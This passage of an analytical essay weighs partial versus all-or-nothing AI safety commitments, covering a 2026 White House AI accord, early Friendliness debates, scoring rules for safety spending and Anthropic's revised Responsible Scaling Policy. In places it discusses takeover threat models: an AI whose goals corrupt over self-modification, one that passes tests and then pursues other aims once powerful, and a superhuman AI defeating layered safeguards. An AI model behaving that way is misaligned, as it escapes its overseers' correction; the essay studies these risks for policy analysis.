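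After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are also to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committee review compliance by that date.

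The dates make it easy to check whether a company has acted, but not whether it has done enough. A company with thousands of employees would satisfy the wording with a team of three. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes passages under which the auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". A very modest system could pass if it does exactly what its designers intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could pass quite different audits.

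The accord also provides no penalty. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes it as a light regulatory approach. Wealthy organisations are promising to supervise themselves, a weakness Hibbard would have recognised. Still, the accord could make a later threshold much easier to enforce. If six leading companies have auditors with access to their records by January, a government that wants to know what share of resources each company spends on safety would only have to add that question to the audits. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the accord's measures into law as the technology develops.

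A federal law could also make enforcement harder. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The bill would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents, and would undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. To halt a model's training, the federal government would have to convince a single court in Washington that the danger was imminent, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no milder measure would work. An order to halt training would expire after 45 days.

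Under such a bill, the government would have to prove in court what Yudkowsky thought officials could not judge. A missed spending threshold would be far easier to prove, and the government could act on it before anyone knew whether the model was dangerous. The draft would leave setting such a threshold mainly to the federal government, since a state could hardly enforce one if it couldn't require the evaluations and reports needed to check it.

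## Should a partial commitment count?

A company that is not legally required to meet a safety threshold may still offer part of what people asked for. It can fall short by giving safety a smaller share of its resources, starting later, building only some of the safety features, acting only if its rivals do the same, or promising the full amount and not delivering it.

A smaller share means less safety work, but the work can start now. Starting late may reduce total safety spending only slightly, but it leaves much less time for research. Suppose a company's budget triples every year and it expects to build a dangerous system in four years. If it waits two years before giving safety 30%, it still spends 90% as much on safety as it would have by starting at once, because most of the money comes at the end, but its researchers have only half as long to learn.

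Whether building only some features should count, as Yudkowsky's 90/10 rule allowed for content, depends on what the missing ones would have prevented. A commitment that is conditional on rivals' actions may never take effect. Failing to deliver on a commitment can do harm that the other shortfalls don't, because people may have relied on the promise. A researcher might have joined OpenAI in 2023 for the compute it promised its safety team but, by most accounts, largely withheld, and a lawmaker might have decided that a company making such promises needed no regulation.

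### The case for all or nothing

In 2001, Yudkowsky considered an AI that had external reference semantics, which make it treat its makers' words as evidence about the right goals, but lacked the other structural features. He thought these semantics alone would make a good outcome substantially more likely, but would not be enough for a hard takeoff "except by accident".

The reason is that such an AI can accept that its goals are wrong but can't represent a flaw in the design of its goal system. While the AI is immature, programmers can repair the design from outside. Eventually it may understand people well enough to predict whatever its programmers would say, and from then on their words give it no new evidence. Knowing everything they would say about its goals doesn't fix a flaw in the design.

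In 2001, Yudkowsky considered a partial design worth building but not worth relying on. He thought that a Friendliness goal, external reference semantics and a counter that stops a program from improving too fast would together give an AI a "nonzero chance" of handling a hard takeoff safely. He recommended them even to a project that would do nothing else, though he called them only a quarter of what a controlled ascent requires.

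He was much stricter by 2008. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he described how, in late 2002, he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realised that they could have destroyed the world. He had argued carefully for going ahead without complete knowledge. He now saw that he was "not being graded on a curve", since even the best project could kill everyone if it wasn't good enough. He compared going ahead to stepping on ground that might hide a landmine. Clever reasons for taking the step don't change whether there is a mine, so the only safe policy was to wait until he knew the ground was safe.

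If he is right, a project that gives safety 10% of its resources when the problem requires 30% gains nothing from its rivals giving only 3%. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he added that people can't negotiate for a slightly easier problem on the grounds that everyone has to compromise sometimes.

Other commenters disagreed. Tim Tyler thought there was probably a range of outcomes, some better than others, and that in that case a pass-or-fail attitude could cause serious problems. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, expected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI. He therefore thought a project that insisted on a full solution first would probably lose the race and have little effect on the future. If somebody was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, Legg preferred one that would probably kill everyone to one that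 almost certainly would.

Vladimir Nesov answered that being first is pointless unless you know that your plan leads to a good outcome. But he also thought that a plan with a known 1% chance of success would be worth using if disaster were otherwise 99.9% certain. This concedes a lot to the gradual view, because it treats raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 1% as worthwhile. The remaining disagreement is about how likely disaster is if the careful project waits.

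### When small improvements are worth nothing

The all-or-nothing view has a mathematical basis if an AI rewrites itself many times. If each change carries an independent chance of corrupting the AI's goals, a billion changes make corruption nearly certain. Yudkowsky made this argument in a comment on Sotala's *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a post that criticised the Singularity Institute's strategy.

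If each change to an AI has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, the goals almost certainly won't survive a billion changes. Making each change a hundred times safer raises the chance of survival to only about 0.005%. Another tenfold improvement raises it to 37%, and one more raises it to 90%. A project could therefore do most of the work of reducing errors and still get little of the benefit.

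The result depends on how many changes happen without anyone checking them. Suppose instead that a company builds ten generations of AI, and each has a 5% chance of acquiring bad goals that the company fails to notice. The chance that all ten turn out well is about 60%. Halving the 5% risk raises that chance to about 78%, so partial progress is valuable in this case. Today's models are closer to this second example, because people test each generation before building the next. Handing AI research over to AI systems could move development towards the first example.

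Yudkowsky gave further reasons in a 2013 discussion with critics, which appears in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). (MIRI is the Singularity Institute's later name.) He wanted developers to take safety seriously from the ground up. He would accept some ordinary parts in a Friendly AI, such as a well-understood vision system, but he doubted that anyone could add a safe design on top of a large finished AI.

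One reason was that wrong goals are harder to detect than wrong beliefs. An AI that believes things fall upwards will make wrong predictions, which the parts that still work correctly can use to detect the mistake. If something changes 10% of the AI's goals, no failed prediction reveals the error, so the AI has no automatic tendency to correct it, even though the other 90% are still right.

Yudkowsky distrusted test results from conditions unlike those the AI will eventually face. For example, an AI that aims to produce smiles, and can only do so by making people happy, could pass 10,000 tests of whether it makes people happy. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiley faces directly, it no longer needs to make people happy. He didn't believe that statistical testing could give even 90% confidence in a superintelligence. He thought that a team that really had reached 90% could probably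 reach 99.99999% with a little more effort, and should.

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, preferred a sliding scale. The more technical safety research people have done, the later in a project they can add its results. On this scale, building safety in from the start needs the least technical work but far more effort to persuade other developers. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that many badly designed AIs would be too broken to threaten the world, so AIs that work well might also tend to be safe. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can work without being safe, even though it has to work in order to be safe.

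Later experience partly supports Steinhardt. Developers have added filters that check users' requests to language models, and the models' answers, for help with chemical or biological weapons. These filters reduce misuse without requiring developers to redesign the whole model, but they don't change the model's goals, which were Yudkowsky's main concern.

### The case for improving the odds

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argued that nobody is likely to find a way to guarantee a Friendly AI. A mathematical proof would need major advances in several fields, a precise definition of Friendliness, and perhaps a formal description of the physical world. They proposed instead to make AI "significantly more likely than not" to be Friendly. Their suggestions include teaching an AI ethics through practice as well as rules, giving it stable top-level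 goals, and keeping its early self-improvement slow, with people closely involved.

If Goertzel and Pitt are right that a guarantee is impossible, no project can meet a threshold that requires one, so the threshold can't help anyone choose between a careful developer and a reckless one. That is a good reason to give credit for partial work, but it doesn't show that such work is enough. A 60% chance of a Friendly AI is arguably "significantly more likely than not", yet it leaves a 40% chance of something else. Goertzel and Pitt also admit that nobody can estimate how far their methods would shift the odds.

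Their last suggestion is to develop advanced AI soon, before better infrastructure lets less ethical groups rush ahead by brute force. Yudkowsky had a similar fear about abundant computing power. But the advice also suited its proponents, who were building an AI system called OpenCog, and it leaves less time for the ethical theory they wanted to develop alongside the software.

Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, had already attacked the argument for demanding proof. He couldn't find a clear statement of it, so he reconstructed one. In his reconstruction, an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design would probably go through a hard takeoff. The resulting superhuman AI would probably have one of the many kinds of mind that don't fit complex and fragile human values, so it would not keep people happy or even alive. Goertzel thought this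 reasoning made sense given its premises, but he did not accept them.

His criticism matters for partial commitments because a slower takeoff would give a project time to find and fix its mistakes. It is a much weaker argument against spending heavily on safety. If "probably" means a 70% chance for each of the two steps, the chance of disaster is 49%. At 20% each, it is 4%, which is still far more than society accepts from aircraft or nuclear plants.

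Sotala and a co-author illustrated the gradual case with numbers, preferring a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety to a 10% chance of achieving 100% safety. Multiplying the figures gives a 16% chance of a safe outcome for the imperfect method and 10% for the perfect one. They wanted researchers to pursue both, partly because programmers would introduce errors when implementing even a provably safe design.

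Yudkowsky replied that the 40% is an illusion. He had seen many inventors give a 40% chance of working to ideas that he knew had no chance. He argued that people who are content with such an estimate never examine the problem closely enough to discover that their chance of disaster is nearly 100%, not 60%. In the example, the imperfect method is better only if its real safety is above 25%, so an overconfident estimate could easily reverse the decision.

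Partial work can falsely reassure people, but that danger has more to do with how they judge the work than with whether they should do it. A project can install an imperfect safeguard without giving a numerical estimate of how well it works, and pay outsiders to look for flaws. Sotala and his co-author also made a fair point about confidence on the other side when they argued that an intuitive estimate of 99% really means about 70%.

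False reassurance can also change what a company does. Suppose a safeguard cuts the chance of disaster from 10% to 5% per launch. If it makes the company confident enough to launch three systems instead of one, the total chance of disaster rises from 10% to about 14%, even though the safeguard works as designed.

In the same discussion, one commenter defended using several imperfect safeguards together. If two safeguards each miss half of all failures, and their misses are unrelated, only a quarter of failures get past both. Another commenter answered that a superhuman AI would find a single weakness that defeats them all. Yudkowsky accepted extra safeguards as a fallback, provided the builders abandon their approach if an alarm goes off. He thought fixing the detected problem and carrying on would be suicidal.

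### Training people and setting norms

A partial commitment can also help later projects. A company that starts with ten safety researchers has people who can train the next hundred, while a company that waits until it can afford a full programme has to find all its researchers at once. This argument is plausible if the first researchers have enough compute and influence to learn something useful.

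There is some evidence that partial commitments also set norms. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) reported that the policy had pushed its staff to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, also credits such policies with providing a foundation for later rules in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic is judging its own influence in its report, and its rivals may have had other reasons to act. Still, the timing supports the view that one company's imperfect commitment can spread to others.

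Critics can reply that companies use safety work as publicity. If a small safety team attracts nearly as much praise as a large one, a company has little reason to enlarge it. The company can also point to the team when it argues against regulation. Refusing credit for anything below the threshold would remove the publicity benefit, but it would also remove a reason to do a small amount of safety work. A better remedy is to give companies credit for what they measurably deliver rather than what they announce, and to insist that they publish any shortfall, since reporting 10% when 30% was requested makes poor advertising.

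### Three ways to score the same project

Suppose the threshold for safety spending is 30% of a project's budget and the project spends 10%. It would get no credit under a strict rule and a third of full credit under a proportional one.

A third rule allows for diminishing benefits. Suppose the benefit of a safety share s is 1 − exp(−5s), where 1 would mean removing all the risk. The benefit is then 39% at a share of 10% and 78% at a share of 30%, so a project that commits 10% against a 30% threshold gets about half the credit it would get for meeting the threshold.

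| Share delivered | Strict threshold | Proportional rule | Diminishing benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 17% | 28% |
| 10% | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| 20% | 0% | 67% | 81% |
| 29% | 0% | 97% | 99% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The strict rule is right if safety work achieves almost nothing until it is complete. The AI that rewrites itself a billion times is close to such a case. Another example is an experiment that needs a minimum number of chips, since a third of them might produce no result. Even then, the rule is accurate only if the danger disappears at about 30%. If the necessary share is 45%, a project that gives 30% is no safer than one that gives 10%.

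The proportional rule fits work in which every unit does the same amount of good. For example, if a company monitors a random sample of its AI agents' actions, checking 10% of them would catch about a third as many incidents as checking 30%. But if benefits rose in a straight line, there would be no obvious reason to stop at 30%.

If researchers can tell which projects are most useful and do those first, it is natural to assume diminishing benefits. The credit a partial share deserves then depends on how quickly the benefits diminish. Replacing the 5 in the formula with 1 lowers the credit for a 10% share to 37%, and replacing it with 20 raises it to 87%. Nobody has measured the right number for AI safety. Benefits could also grow faster than spending at first, while a new team builds its tools. If they grew with the square of the share, a 10% share would get only 11% credit.

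The rules also give companies different incentives. Under a strict 30% threshold, a company that can't get above 20% has no reason to spend anything on safety, while one at 29% has a very strong reason to add the last percentage point. The other rules reward every increase, but they make it easier to stop short of 30%.

Partial credit is a sensible way to compare projects but a poor way to license them, because a project can earn credit for reducing its risk and still be too dangerous to launch. A project that earns half the credit isn't necessarily half as dangerous. If it would have a 40% chance of causing a disaster without safety work, the formula leaves a 24% chance when 10% of its resources go to safety and a 9% chance when 30% do. A donor choosing between two projects should prefer a 24% risk to a 40% one, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a launch should find 24% intolerable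 and might well reject 9% too.

### Anthropic's conditional commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy relied on if-then commitments. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. On 24 February, the company replaced that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

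Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if one company pauses while careless rivals continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The company that pauses also loses the ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

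In its announcement, Anthropic added three difficulties:

- Its tests no longer gave clear answers. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
- Governments had moved slowly and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
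- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

The last difficulty is a good reason not to promise that the safeguards will be ready. It is a weaker reason to drop the promise to pause, because a pause is meant for when the safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic could have weakened the definitions of its higher safety levels until they were easy to meet. Instead, it openly admitted that it would not keep the old promise, which was more honest.

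The new policy contains some commitments to delay, which concern "highly capable" models. The February version defined these as models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. The table also includes the situation these commitments don't cover.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
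| All rivals with such models can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own risk reduction at least matches theirs |
| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Rivals are close and at least one lacks strong safety measures | No commitment to delay |

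Anthropic's commitment does not cover the dangerous race that people worry about most. Where the company does promise to delay on its own, it can end the delay once it loses its lead, which could happen within months.

Anthropic narrowed the gap in April with changes it called mostly clarifications. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the same commitments but adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which is not a promise to pause. It also clarifies that a model doesn't cross the relevant threshold merely because AI tools make progress much faster than it would be without them. If overall progress is steady or slowing, the commitments about highly capable models don't apply.

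The policy had already moved away from a fixed number in October 2024. It had specified using 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities during tests, and Anthropic replaced this with a more general requirement. The 1% covered only one kind of testing, so it was far narrower than a share for all safety work, but outsiders could at least have asked whether the company met it.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

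Critics of the February change disagree about what the earlier commitments meant. In the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter quoted an earlier explanation of if-then commitments, under which a company would delay "if needed" to get its safeguards ready. The commenter thought it would be strange to read this as excluding cases where rivals don't delay, but conceded another participant's point that the explanation also discusses "escape clauses" and relies mainly on government policy to bring about change.

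Anthropic's own words support the stricter reading. The February policy describes the previous one as a commitment to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The company therefore removed an unconditional promise, even if it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Hendrycks's complaint that it weakened its commitments is justified. That doesn't settle whether the new commitments are worse for the world, because the old promise would not have protected anyone if the company had abandoned it under pressure.

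A board member quoted by Semafor defended flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". This is an odd image for a defence of flexibility. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and he survives because he can't change course when he is most tempted to. A company promises in advance to pause so that it will keep to that decision when it is most tempted to continue.

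### Does a condition solve the race or empty the promise?

A promise to be careful if rivals are can end a race when each company prefers shared caution to winning alone. Suppose two companies each get 3 points if both are careful and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the careful one gets 0. Each wants to be careful as long as the other is, so a conditional promise removes the only reason to race, which is the fear of being the only careful one.

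Now suppose that racing alone is worth 4 points instead of 2. Each company then does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would rather be cautious together than race each other. Each would be tempted to break a conditional promise as soon as its rival slowed down, so the promise needs inspectors and penalties. Which example is closer to reality depends on how much company leaders fear a disaster compared with how much they want to win.

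Two companies that each promise to be careful if the other is can both keep their word while racing. To prevent this, one has to go first or both must start on an agreed date. Treaties often deal with this problem by taking effect once a set number of countries have ratified them. Anthropic's policy requires it to match its rivals' safety measures only after it has strong evidence that those measures exist. If every developer adopted the same rule, they could all wait for one another. Anthropic intends to invest in visible demonstrations of its own safety, which could help start the process, but it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether this requirement applies. Outside auditors with access to several companies could supply some of that information.

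Anthropic also assumes that one company pausing alone achieves little or makes matters worse. In Gan's race model, by contrast, one company's restraint lowers the risk, partly because its rivals slow down too. But the companies in Gan's model are equally careful, while Anthropic assumes that the company that pauses is more careful than the others. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic later in 2026 suggest that companies can withstand at least short delays. Anthropic can end such a delay whenever it likes without breaking a promise, which it could not do under a binding commitment.

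A promise that depends on every rival taking part quickly becomes less likely to take effect as the number of rivals grows. Suppose a company promises a 30% safety share only if five rivals do the same, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so. The probability that all five do is 33%, so the company's expected safety share is just under 10%. An unconditional promise of 10% would be about as valuable, and more so if each additional increase in the share brings less benefit. The conditional promise compares better if it persuades rivals to join, which is the main reason to make one.

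A company could avoid most of this loss by making the condition gradual. It might give safety 10% whatever happens and add 4 points for each of the five rivals that does its part. Safety would then get 30% if every rival did its part, and an average of 26% if each had the same 80% chance of doing so.
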